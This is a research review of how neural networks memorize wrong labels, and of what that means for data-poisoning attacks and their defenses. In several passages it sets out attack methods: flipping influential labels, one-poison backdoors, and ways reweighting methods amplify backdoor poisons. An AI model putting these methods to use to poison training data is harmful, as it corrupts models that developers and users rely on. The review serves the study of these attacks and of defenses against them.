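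Results of this kind also depend on how many labels are actually wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Zhu and Kang (2026), concerns a method that rewards a language model when its answer matches a stored one. Earlier work had reported that, on a set of mathematics problems, a model trained on entirely incorrect stored answers came within 5% of one trained on clean data. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly incorrect answers were correct. After they removed these, the gap was 9%. As the share of incorrect answers rose from 10% to 100%, the performance loss grew from 1.5% to 9.8%.

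Human mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples used to train models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. People often repeat the same mistake, so their errors should be less likely to cancel out than random ones.

### Mislabeled images from outside the task

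In their experiment most directly relevant to isolated poisons, Rolnick and colleagues varied the source of the mislabeled images. They trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and added images from one of three sources, each with a random CIFAR-10 label. Images from CIFAR-10 itself lowered accuracy the most. Images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, lowered it about half as much. White noise with the same average brightness and variation as the photographs did not lower it, however much they added.

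The buffer argument predicts this result. A network can fit a wrong label on white noise by changing its predictions in a part of the input space that contains no test photographs. CIFAR-100 images resemble the test photographs more closely, so fitting wrong labels on them also changes the network's predictions for some test photographs.

However, the random labels would have partly canceled out in all three cases, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of distance. An attacker would also have no reason to use white noise, and could choose images that look like the ones the model will have to classify. Rolnick and colleagues state that they studied only noise from a random process, not from an adversary.

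### Two readings of the same result

Surveys have drawn a different conclusion from random-label experiments. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, take the findings of Zhang and colleagues to mean that deep networks are "highly susceptible to label flipping attacks". They argue that learning the wrong labels distorts a network's decision boundaries. *Memorization in deep learning* also relies on these findings, and traces the weakness to the training process. But Zhao and colleagues also write that networks can memorize poisons without losing much performance on benign examples. They present this as a danger because it lets an attacker hide a backdoor. For indiscriminate poisoning, however, it amounts to the buffer argument.

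The experiment with fully random labels doesn't show whether memorizing wrong labels does harm. Test accuracy fell to chance because the labels contained no information about the classes, and a network that hadn't fitted them would have done no better. Corrupting only some of the labels raised test error, which rules out the idea that memorizing wrong labels is always harmless. But each wrong label also replaced a correct one, so the rise combines the harm from memorizing errors with the harm from having less correct data.

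Becker and colleagues added label noise to ImageNet and discouraged memorization by penalizing the network whenever an extra layer could predict an image's random second label. Test accuracy improved substantially with the same amount of correct data, so some of the damage from label noise must have come from memorization itself, not just from having less correct data. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, however, the penalty lowered test accuracy.

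Experiments with arithmetic show that the harm from wrong labels can range from almost nothing to severe. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on additions, some with wrong answers such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to answer even these sums correctly, then memorized the wrong answers. By the end, they reproduced the wrong answers and solved new sums with near-perfect accuracy. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models trained with about 80% label noise still learned the underlying rule internally, but fitting the wrong labels suppressed it.

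In Lu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the same label flips reduced the accuracy of logistic regression far more than that of a convolutional network. This counts against the idea that the ability to memorize itself makes large networks vulnerable to poisoning, because the convolutional network can memorize more and should then have lost more accuracy.

The better evidence for vulnerability in the survey by Zhao and colleagues comes from attacks. One attack on malware detection clusters the training examples to find the most influential ones, then flips only their labels. Flipping a small set of labels chosen this way can do far more damage than flipping labels at random.

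## How networks learn and store wrong labels during training

Final test accuracy measures how much harm wrong labels have done, but not what happened to the correct pattern inside the network. The network may have kept that pattern, lost part of it, or learned it and then covered it with memorized labels. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by following networks through training and then examining or altering their parts. They have worked almost entirely with random label noise, so any conclusions about an attacker's poisons are inferences.

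### Shared patterns before exceptions

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared how networks learn real data and noise. They trained the same network 100 times, each time from different starting weights and for one pass through the data. With real data, the networks got some examples right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. With random noise in place of the images, no example was reliably easier than another. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorize exceptions later.

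The survey *Memorization in deep learning* attributes this order to the same canceling of random wrong labels that Rolnick and colleagues described. The strength of each label's push helps explain why memorization follows. With the usual loss for classifiers, an example pushes the score for its labeled class up by 1 minus that class's predicted probability, and pushes the score for every other class down by that class's predicted probability. Suppose there are 100 similar dogs, ten of them labeled "cat", and the network gives all 100 the same probability p of being a dog. The correct labels push the dog score up by 90(1 − p), and the wrong labels push it down by 10p. At p = 0.5, that is 45 against 5. The pushes balance at p = 0.9, where each wrong label pushes nine times as hard as each correct one. After that, the network can lower its loss further only by distinguishing the ten mislabeled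 dogs from the other 90.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with 10% random wrong labels. They found that the mislabeled images contributed about as much to the gradient as all the others together. For most of the time the network was memorizing the wrong labels, the two contributions had a cosine similarity below −0.75, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that fitting the wrong labels may not be harmless. But we would expect the two contributions to be equal and opposite whenever training has nearly converged, whether or not the memorized labels worsen predictions for other images.

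Test accuracy over time is better evidence of harm. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST after giving a fixed share of the digits a random wrong label.

| Share of wrong labels | Mislabeled digits classified correctly after 5 passes | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 passes |
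|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

With wrong labels, test accuracy peaked between the third and sixth pass through the data. The networks had memorized a tenth of the wrong labels by about passes 10 to 12, half by passes 18 to 23, and at least 96% by the end. Accuracy fell while the training data stayed the same, so the fall cannot be explained by a shortage of correct labels, a factor that complicates Zhang and colleagues' results. With 20% wrong labels, the best accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points below the clean network's, but further training lowered accuracy by another 11.8 points, which stopping early would have avoided.

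The memorized labels also affected many digits outside the training set. With 20% of the labels wrong, one-nearest-neighbor would misclassify roughly 20% of test digits, while the network misclassified 14.5%. With 80% wrong, the network did no better than one-nearest-neighbor. For this network and these large shares of noise, the buffer argument's second claim, that the fit stays local, held only weakly.

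### Correct sums beneath wrong answers

Arithmetic makes it easier to see what happens to the correct pattern, because the rule is known exactly. *Reason to Rote* mainly studied four-layer transformers trained on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 2,000 of which (5%) had a random answer that was wrong in every digit. By training step 4,000, the models gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the corrupted sums, although they had never seen the correct answers. They began to memorize the wrong answers only after about step 5,000.

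Even after memorizing the corrupted sums, the model still worked out much of the correct answer and replaced it at the end. The study used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the output of earlier layers. For these sums, the next-to-last layer gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. When given the correct first digit, the model completed the rest of the true sum almost perfectly. A language model with half a billion parameters, trained from scratch on the same task, also computed correct answers in its early layers and overwrote them later.

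A second task showed that the memorized answers depended on the correct calculation. The models learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, a model must first identify the mentor. Erasing the mentor's identity from the model's intermediate layers also made it worse at reproducing memorized wrong answers, even though it could in principle recall those without identifying the mentor. The effect on correct answers was greater.

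Memorizing a wrong answer could change individual neurons only slightly. In one corrupted example, 3536 + 4028 was labeled 6108 instead of 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this wrong answer normally responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Memorization preserved that general pattern but reduced the neuron's activation on this sum from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the neuron activations from before memorization, the model lost most of its memorized answers but still solved new sums.

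The network keeps the correct rule and makes an exception for one input, which is close to what the buffer argument predicts for an isolated poisoned example. The exceptions did make the neurons' response patterns noisier overall. The researchers found similar results with 2% and 10% wrong answers, but they expect the models to stop solving new sums correctly if the share becomes large enough.

### Where the exceptions sit

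Image networks can store wrong labels outside their last few layers, where earlier work had placed memorization. Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time and retrained it only on correctly labeled images, keeping the other layers fixed. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all of the mislabeled images their wrong labels, so the other layers had stored enough to reproduce them. Feldman and Zhang also found that memorization happens mostly below the last layer. In the addition models, by contrast, the wrong answer took over mainly at the last layer, so where memorization happens probably depends on the task and the type of network. Maini and colleagues found that the most important layers differed between architectures.

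In one experiment, researchers removed individual neurons, or whole channels in convolutional networks, starting with those that mattered most for a given image. A mislabeled image needed about a third as many removals as a correctly labeled one before its prediction changed. Often about five removals were enough, and the removed neurons or channels were spread over several layers.

The memory may extend beyond these five neurons, because removing a few parts can break a mechanism that depends on many more. In *Reason to Rote*, memorized answers drew on several parts of the input. Disabling important attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text, usually weakened those answers without erasing them. In both studies, a memorized label was easy to disrupt, which would make sense if it is a small correction to an otherwise intact calculation.

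Maini and colleagues also showed that training can force a network to store exceptions in a separate set of neurons. They kept most neurons active for every image but reserved a small fraction, and of these, each training image switched on only the few assigned to it. After training, they turned off all the reserved neurons. The share of mislabeled training images that the network assigned their wrong labels fell from 99% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 0.1% on MNIST. Accuracy on correctly labeled training images fell only slightly, and the ones the network now got wrong were atypical or ambiguous.

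A defender could use this method without knowing which labels are wrong, but would lose some unusual, correctly labeled examples along with the poisons. It might also fail against poisons that share a pattern, because the network could learn that pattern with the neurons that are always active, as it does the features of an ordinary class.

### When wrong labels come first

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports the opposite order of learning. In its main experiments, two-layer networks were trained on addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from 0 after 112. The training data contained half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, some with random wrong answers. At the start of training, the networks fitted the wrong answers somewhat faster than the correct ones, and the gap was larger when fewer answers were wrong.

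The study's explanation is that every training step used all the examples at once. Let L_c and L_n be the total losses on the correct and wrong labels, and N_c and N_n the number of each. A small step lowers the average loss in the two groups at rates proportional to

s_c = ∇L_c · (∇L_c + ∇L_n) / N_c

s_n = ∇L_n · (∇L_c + ∇L_n) / N_n.

Here ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. When N_n, the number of wrong labels, is small, a modest improvement in their total loss can be a large improvement per label. The same wrong labels also contribute to the gradient at every step, whereas in ordinary training the next batch contains different wrong labels that need different changes. According to the study, the early lead of wrong labels should therefore shrink or disappear with small batches. *Reason to Rote* used batches of 2,048 out of 40,000 examples.

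The difference between the tasks may matter as much. The first digit of an ordinary four-digit sum depends mostly on the leading digits of the two numbers, and thousands of training examples share that pattern. In modular addition, a slight change in either number gives a different answer, so the network has no easy approximation to learn first. The networks fitted their training examples long before they could solve new ones, so the comparison early in training was between memorizing correct answers and memorizing wrong ones. Neither study varied the batch size and the task separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

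A further test on MNIST is inconclusive. With 5% wrong labels, a three-layer network reproduced 10.87% of the wrong labels after one full-batch step but only 2.86% of the correct ones. Chance could explain this result, which the study treats as the same effect. A network that is right about 3% of the time misclassifies the other 97% of images, and one in nine of those answers, or 10.8% of the total, will match a randomly chosen wrong label. After the second step, the network reproduced 46.29% of the correct labels and 6.47% of the wrong ones, close to the 6.0% expected by chance. Chance can't explain the modular addition result this way, because with 113 possible answers it would produce less than 1% agreement.

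Although the networks learned wrong answers quickly, larger ones tended to solve new sums better. Once a network was wide enough to fit all its training labels, making it wider generally did not reduce test accuracy if the training settings were suitable. This may be because extra capacity lets a network fit noise without disturbing what it learns from real data, as Arpit and colleagues suggested in 2017. They found that networks needed more neurons to reach their best performance on MNIST when the training set contained noise. On CIFAR-10, however, this held for noise images but not for random labels on real photographs, which are closer to label-flip poisons.

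### A hidden rule

To find the rule hidden in modular addition networks trained with about 80% wrong answers, the study relied on a known solution for networks whose neurons square their inputs. In that solution, each neuron's weights for the two numbers a and b and for a possible answer c follow waves of the same frequency ω, with phases that satisfy φ_a + φ_b = φ_c. The neuron's contribution to the score of answer c then includes a term proportional to

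cos(2πω(a + b − c) / 113),

while the unwanted terms can cancel across neurons. This term is largest when c is the correct sum. Adding it up over all 56 frequencies gives 56 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every other answer.

The trained networks used ReLU instead of squaring, but their weights had formed similar waves. The study kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, and the filtered networks solved new sums almost perfectly, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. The removed frequencies could still reproduce many of the wrong answers but were of little use on new sums. The phases came from training and approximately satisfied the required relation, so the filter did not simply impose the rule. They satisfied the relation less closely as the share of wrong answers grew, which suggests that some of the rule's structure was also damaged.

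A hidden rule is little help to someone using the poisoned model, because the model still gives wrong answers. Recovering the rule here required knowing its form in advance, and no comparable formula exists for telling cats from dogs. A more general method, which kept or removed whole neurons according to their strength, improved accuracy much less because the rule and the memorized answers were spread over many of the same neurons. Filtering also helped less in a transformer, where it raised accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8% and reduced the share of wrong training answers the model reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

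### Measuring memorization as it happens

The simplest measure of memorization is the share M of wrong labels that a network reproduces. As the MNIST test showed, some of these matches can occur by chance. Baygorrea and Gomes correct for this with

κ = (M − M_chance) / (1 − M_chance),

where M_chance is the share expected if the predictions did not depend on which examples had wrong labels.

The correction matters most when wrong labels follow a pattern. In one test, Baygorrea and Gomes labeled 40% of the images of each digit as the next digit, so 40% of the 3s were labeled "4". After one pass, the network reproduced 21.0% of the wrong labels, but M_chance was 19.4%, which makes κ only about 2%. The network had learned to call some 3s "4" whether or not those images were mislabeled, and had not memorized particular images. With 10% of the labels changed in this way, it reproduced only 0.8%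 of the wrong labels after one pass. An attacker can therefore exploit early learning by using a consistent wrong label, but in this experiment that required mislabeling a large share of each class.

Baygorrea and Gomes also measure memorization as information. Let Y be the true class, Ỹ the label in the training set and Ŷ the prediction. Their measure is

I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y) / H(Ỹ | Y).

The numerator is how much the prediction reveals about the training label to someone who already knows the true class, and the denominator is the most it could reveal. The measure is 0 if predictions do not depend on which examples have wrong labels and 1 if the network reproduces every training label. In the runs with random wrong labels, it reached 0.86 to 0.94 on training images. The measure can also detect a wrong label's effect on a prediction when the network does not reproduce that label. With 80% wrong labels,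 at around the 16th pass, the network gave 36% of the mislabeled images a class that was neither their true class nor their training label.

Both measures require the true labels, which a defender usually lacks. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, instead track the gradients that individual examples produce in the network's last layer. They find the principal directions in which these gradients vary and the share q_k of the total variance along each one, then calculate the effective rank,

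exp(−Σ q_k log q_k).

The effective rank is m when the variance is spread evenly over m directions. In an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the effective rank rose as the network memorized wrong labels and fell once it had fitted them. The peak averaged 28.9 with clean labels, 62.7 with 20% wrong labels and 97.1 with 60%.

Wrong labels caused most of the increase in the gradients' effective rank. When half the labels were wrong, 95 of the 100 images that raised it most were mislabeled. When the wrong labels were human annotators' mistakes, 94 of the top 100 were mislabeled, although only 40% of the images examined were. Correctly labeled images that were hard to fit contributed almost nothing. This pattern resembles the linear theory of Bartlett and colleagues, in which a model can fit noise harmlessly along many weak directions. However, effective rank does not measure damage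 to predictions.

Effective rank is also of limited use for finding poisons. Across all images in the test with half the labels wrong, a mislabeled image ranked above a correctly labeled one only 68% of the time. Bathula and Joshi do not present their measure as a general detector or a rule for when to stop training. Poisons that put the same wrong label on similar images would produce similar gradients, so they might raise the effective rank much less than random errors do.

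Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, test how easily a network would memorize new, random labels. At intervals during training, they randomly label a batch of images, train a copy of the network on that batch for one step and record how much the loss falls. They call the average fall susceptibility. Across various networks trained on CIFAR-10, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of wrong training labels each network had memorized.

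In another experiment, two networks that had already finished training learned a single wrong label, "cat" for a photograph of a deer. The network trained on clean labels took 99 steps to memorize it, while the one trained with 50% label noise took two. If the same is true within a single training run, poisons a network has already memorized could make it fit later ones sooner. That would be evidence against treating poisons as independent, although the experiment measured only how fast each network learned the label, not how many other predictions changed.

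## Why networks memorize rare examples, valid or poisoned

A network that never memorized individual labels would ignore isolated poisons, but it would also make more mistakes on unusual inputs with valid labels. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proposed this as the reason the most accurate networks fit nearly every training label, including wrong ones. Research on benign overfitting had shown that fitting noise can be harmless. Feldman makes the stronger claim that, on many natural datasets, no learning algorithm can come close to the best possible accuracy without memorizing labels, some of which will be useless or wrong.

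### Common and rare subpopulations

Feldman models data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species, each seen close up, in flight or half hidden by leaves. A few subpopulations are common, and a long tail of others are rare. In a Zipf distribution, a standard model of such data, the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. A training set of n examples contains many singletons, each the only example of its subpopulation.

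When a training set of n examples contains only one from some subpopulation, a learner often cannot infer that example's label from the others, so it can fit the label only by memorizing it. Doing so can correct the learner's predictions for the whole subpopulation, which may be about one input in n or so rare that the gain is almost nothing. A single example is not enough to distinguish these cases.

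In the simplest version of the model, each subpopulation has a random frequency and a single label. Feldman proves that for any learning algorithm

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons not fitted),

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The probability that a subpopulation appears exactly once among n examples is nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once. An algorithm that gets a singleton wrong gets its whole subpopulation wrong, which on average adds τ₁ to the error.

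For a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and an algorithm that guessed the labels of singletons would have an error about 7 percentage points higher. This difference almost disappears if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, because nearly every singleton then comes from a subpopulation too rare to affect the error much.

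### A numerical case

Feldman also describes a distribution whose subpopulations have only two frequencies, which makes the calculation easy. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and two equally likely classes. Half of all inputs come from "atypical" subpopulations and half from much rarer "outlier" subpopulations.

| | Atypical | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 500 | 500,000 |
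| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected singletons in the training set | 184 | 500 |
| Accuracy gained by fitting them instead of guessing | 9.2 points | 0.025 points |

A learner given the frequencies could skip the 500 outliers with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the frequencies, it can't distinguish among the 684 lone examples, whose average frequency is 0.27 in 1,000, so it has to fit all of them to be sure of gaining the 9.2 points.

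Now suppose that 30 of the 684 labels, chosen at random, are wrong, as in label noise rather than poisoning. Compared with guessing, memorizing all 684 labels gains about 8.8 points from the correct ones and loses 0.4 from the wrong ones, a net gain of 8.4. In Feldman's extension to noisy labels, the extra error from not fitting a singleton is proportional to the margin by which its given label is more likely to be right than any other. Here the margin is 0.956 − 0.044, or about 0.91. Memorizing noisy labels is still the best policy as long as this margin is positive.

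An attacker who knew the frequencies could flip 30 atypical labels instead. A network that memorized those would mispredict 3% of inputs, compared with 0.8% for the random flips. The damage still grows only in proportion to the number of poisons, because in this example each label affects only its own subpopulation.

In a well-represented subpopulation, the other examples reveal the correct label even if one example is mislabeled. Feldman notes that memorizing the wrong label is then unnecessary and can be harmful. Rare subpopulations have few other examples to provide this protection. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate prediction requires at least m clean examples, no defense can tolerate more than roughly n/m poisons in a training set of n. Seeing a subpopulation of frequency α once takes about 1/α examples, so the limit is about αn poisons, or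 one poison for a subpopulation that typically appears once in the training set.

### From one image to its relatives

Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so memorizing one is useful only if it also changes the network's predictions for others of the same kind. Feldman calls this effect coupling, and the error added by not fitting a singleton is proportional to the coupling's strength. A one-nearest-neighbor classifier has complete coupling if each subpopulation forms a tight, separate cluster. Feldman proves that certain linear classifiers have strong coupling when dimensions far outnumber examples and the subpopulations point in nearly orthogonal directions. For neural networks, Feldman argues only that coupling is likely.

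Coupling also determines how much harm an isolated poisoned example does. If a correct label on one rare bird improves predictions for similar birds, a wrong label should worsen them. The buffer argument requires that the effect not spread beyond those similar birds. Feldman's theorem does not show this, because it gives a minimum for the error added by failing to memorize, not a limit on how far a memorized label's effect can spread.

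### Measuring memorization and influence

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on ordinary datasets, with no attacker and no added label noise. They trained 4,000 models on random subsets of MNIST, 4,000 on random subsets of CIFAR-100, and 2,000 on random subsets of ImageNet. By their error bound, the standard error of an estimate is at most about 0.035 with 4,000 models and 0.05 with 2,000.

About 32% of ImageNet training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. They were a mix of unusual valid images, ambiguous ones and mislabeled ones. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6, so as a group they were more useful than average despite some wrong labels.

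Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorized training image strongly helped the network classify a test image of the same class. They required the training image to have a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
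| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

When a training image's influence on a test image was above 0.4, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. More than 80% of the influences were weaker, and those pairs mostly showed very similar subjects in unrelated photographs. Most affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts for singletons.

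The best evidence that the effect stays local comes from a further test on CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images that appeared in the pairs and retrained the network 100 times. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and the 888 paired test images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Accuracy on these images fell from 72% to 45%, while accuracy on the other 9,112 fell by about 0.2 points, which is within the measurement error. Even together, hundreds of memorized examples therefore affected almost only closely related test images.

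Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster method that retrained only the last layer, using features from a network already trained on all of CIFAR-100. It found 38 images with memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The trained features had already placed the memorized images close to others with the same label. The faster method still found 457 high-influence pairs, but most of them had no visual similarity.

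Whether a poison is isolated depends on its neighbors in the network's feature space, which memorization can change. An image of a dog labeled "cat" may lie among clean dogs in the features of a network that never trained on it, but among cats once a network has memorized it. A defender who examines only the last layer of the poisoned network could easily miss it.

### Do poisons behave like rare examples?

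Feldman and Zhang's results for valid images suggest, but do not establish, that an isolated poison affects only a few similar images. They looked only for helpful influence within a class, so their pairs could not include a dog labeled "cat" that worsened predictions for other dogs. Their estimates also could not detect very weak influences, which can add up. An influence of −0.001 on each of 10,000 test images reduces accuracy as much as an influence of −0.5 on each of 20. The retraining test shows that weak, widespread effects were small for valid images, but the effects of wrong labels might be different.

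Studies of mislabeled examples confirm that networks memorize them, but show less about how much they affect other predictions. In a test on MNIST with 20% random wrong labels, *f-INE* (2025) ranks training examples by their influence on themselves, because mislabeled ones tend to score high. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) finds that the ten training images most harmful to the prediction for one misclassified MNIST digit all had flipped labels. The error thus seems to have come from the combined effect of several flipped labels. For a misclassified medical scan, only three of the ten most harmful images had flipped labels. These are individual cases, and influence functions approximate the effect of removing an example without retraining the network.

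Human labeling errors are less isolated than synthetic ones. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) compares memorization scores for both kinds of error on CIFAR-10. Networks learned more of the human errors without memorizing them, apparently because they had learned wrong features from those errors.

Poisons can also mask one another's influence when researchers remove only one at a time. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) reports a CIFAR-10 test with 20 poisons in which removing a single poison often changed the loss hardly more than removing a correct example, possibly for this reason.

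The effects of valid examples seem to be additive. *Datamodels* (2022) predicts a network's output on a test image by summing a fixed weight for each training image present. These sums also predicted the effect of removing chosen groups of images. This fits the buffer argument's fourth claim, that poisons do not reinforce one another, but the evidence comes from removing ordinary images, not from adding images that an attacker designed to work together.

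Attackers can also give a single training example unusually wide influence. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) describes attacks that made visually imperceptible changes to images in a training set of 1,800. Changing two training images flipped the prediction for 77% of 591 test images, each attacked separately with its own changes. The paper also reports changes to a single training image that flipped several test predictions at once. Each training image probably had more influence than it would in a large dataset because there were so few.

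In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, one poison can create a backdoor that works on any input carrying the attacker's mark, even if the input does not otherwise resemble the poison. The poison acts mainly in directions in which clean data hardly vary, so predictions for ordinary inputs barely change, and the researchers saw no loss of accuracy on datasets including MNIST and CIFAR-10. For indiscriminate poisoning, this result supports the buffer argument.

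*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare features can help a network handle new combinations of them. If so, a wrong label on a rare feature, even an accidental one, could cause errors on combinations that the training set never contained, as well as on similar examples.

### What it costs to block memorization

A defense that stops any one example from changing predictions much also stops the network from learning from singletons. Feldman considers algorithms that keep every memorization score below a cap γ. Strong regularization and model compression can keep the scores this low, and two formal guarantees ensure it. Uniform stability, which can protect predictions against poisoning, means that changing one training example shifts the probabilities of the predicted labels by at most γ. Differential privacy means that changing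 one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance.

The theory predicts that such limits reduce accuracy most for small groups. One example has ten classes, 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies and a cap of 0.5. With 50,000 training examples, the cap adds about 1.5 percentage points to a best possible error of 1.8%. With 10,000 examples, it adds 3.5 points to a best possible error of 11.3%. If a dataset combined two groups of these sizes, the smaller would lose more than twice as much accuracy. Differential privacy with ε = ln 6, or about 1.8, increases error by the same amount in this model.

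Arpit and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from experiments in which several kinds of regularization made networks worse at fitting random labels without much reducing test accuracy on true labels. Feldman replies that most of those networks still fitted nearly all the true labels, so they had not stopped memorizing. Only two of the methods noticeably reduced training accuracy, to about 97%, and with those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy.

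Recent work on compression is consistent with the prediction about small groups. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reports that removing parameters from medical imaging networks harmed recognition of rare diseases most. This held for every dataset, architecture and pruning method in the study, although some methods did much less damage than others.

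Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured the trade-off using backdoor, targeted and subpopulation attacks rather than scattered label flips. They tested EPIc, a filter that repeatedly removes training examples whose gradients differ from the others'. It removed most of the poisons, but also removed valid examples from the smallest groups at a similar rate. These groups were blond men in a collection of celebrity faces and water birds photographed on land in a collection of bird images.

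To measure the effect on accuracy, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared the ordinary filter with a version that could not remove examples of underrepresented groups. On the faces, accuracy for the worst-performing group was 40.5% with the ordinary filter and 54.8% with the modified one. Overall accuracy was about 94% with both, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the harm. On the bird images, the gap in worst-group accuracy was 3 to 7 points, but results varied widely over the three runs.

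The opposite approach helps attackers. Some methods try to improve accuracy on small groups by repeating the training examples that a first model gets wrong when they train a second. In the face dataset, one such method selected 96.7% of the blond men but also 99.9% of the poisoned examples. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers excluded the poisoned examples from the selection. Combining this kind of method with the filter did not solve the problem.

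### Telling wrong labels from rare ones

Feldman's argument that a learner cannot distinguish useful examples from useless ones applies to singletons. A defender has more evidence that an image is mislabeled when the training set contains many similar images with correct labels. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method for discarding half of a training set. On CIFAR-100 with 20% random wrong labels, the half it kept included only 116 of the 10,000 mislabeled images, compared with about 5,000 expected from a random selection.

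*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) finds that a network's uncertainty cannot reliably separate mislabeled images from difficult but correctly labeled ones, such as a harmless mole that is hard to recognize. Persistent disagreement between the network's predictions and the label is more informative. Predictions usually contradicted a wrong label throughout training, but for difficult valid images they matched the label only some of the time.

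Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove a related result about label flips. Suppose a model gives the dogs in its easiest group an average probability of 0.95 of being dogs. If an attacker relabels some of them as cats, the model gives their new label a probability of only 0.05, lower than the average for any valid group. Under further assumptions about how much these probabilities vary, the poisons will very likely have a higher loss than valid minority examples. A method that repeats high-loss examples will therefore repeat the poisons too. A filter that removes high-loss examples, however, could remove the poisons first. An attacker could make this harder by flipping labels in a group that the model finds difficult.

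Limiting memorization can even raise overall accuracy when enough labels are wrong, as Becker and colleagues found by adding label noise to ImageNet. With 10% noise, their penalty on memorization reduced the network's fit to the wrong labels, while its accuracy on correctly labeled training images stayed high. But overall test accuracy would not reveal whether accuracy had fallen on rare subpopulations, as the experiments with faces showed.

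Some newer filters compare the training data with a small set of trusted examples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these filters to remove minority examples along with poisons if the trusted set contains too few minority examples. A balanced trusted set free of poisons might avoid this, but a defender would have to find and check enough examples of each rare group.

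## What scattered wrong labels still cost

Memorizing a rare example usually helps a network if the label is valid and does a little harm if it is wrong. An attacker who scatters many wrong labels through a training set relies on these small harms adding up. Researchers have measured the total harm mainly with random label noise rather than deliberate poisoning. They found that when a network fits every wrong label, its error rate on test inputs tends to be about equal to the fraction of training labels that are wrong. Stopping training earlier can make the loss of accuracy much smaller.

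### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens to their error as the training set grows while the share of wrong labels stays fixed. Let Rₙ be the average test error after training on n examples, R\* the lowest error that any classifier could achieve, and K the number of classes, which they assume are equally common. As n goes to infinity, overfitting is

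- benign if Rₙ approaches R\*;
- tempered if Rₙ approaches a value between R\* and 1 − 1/K;
- catastrophic if Rₙ approaches 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing.

When the model predicts numbers instead of classes, the measure is squared error, and catastrophic means that the error grows without limit.

To tell these cases apart, Mallinar and colleagues use a noise profile, which gives the limiting error for each level of noise. For a classifier trained with a share p of its labels flipped, it is

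P(p) = the limit of the expected test error as n → ∞.

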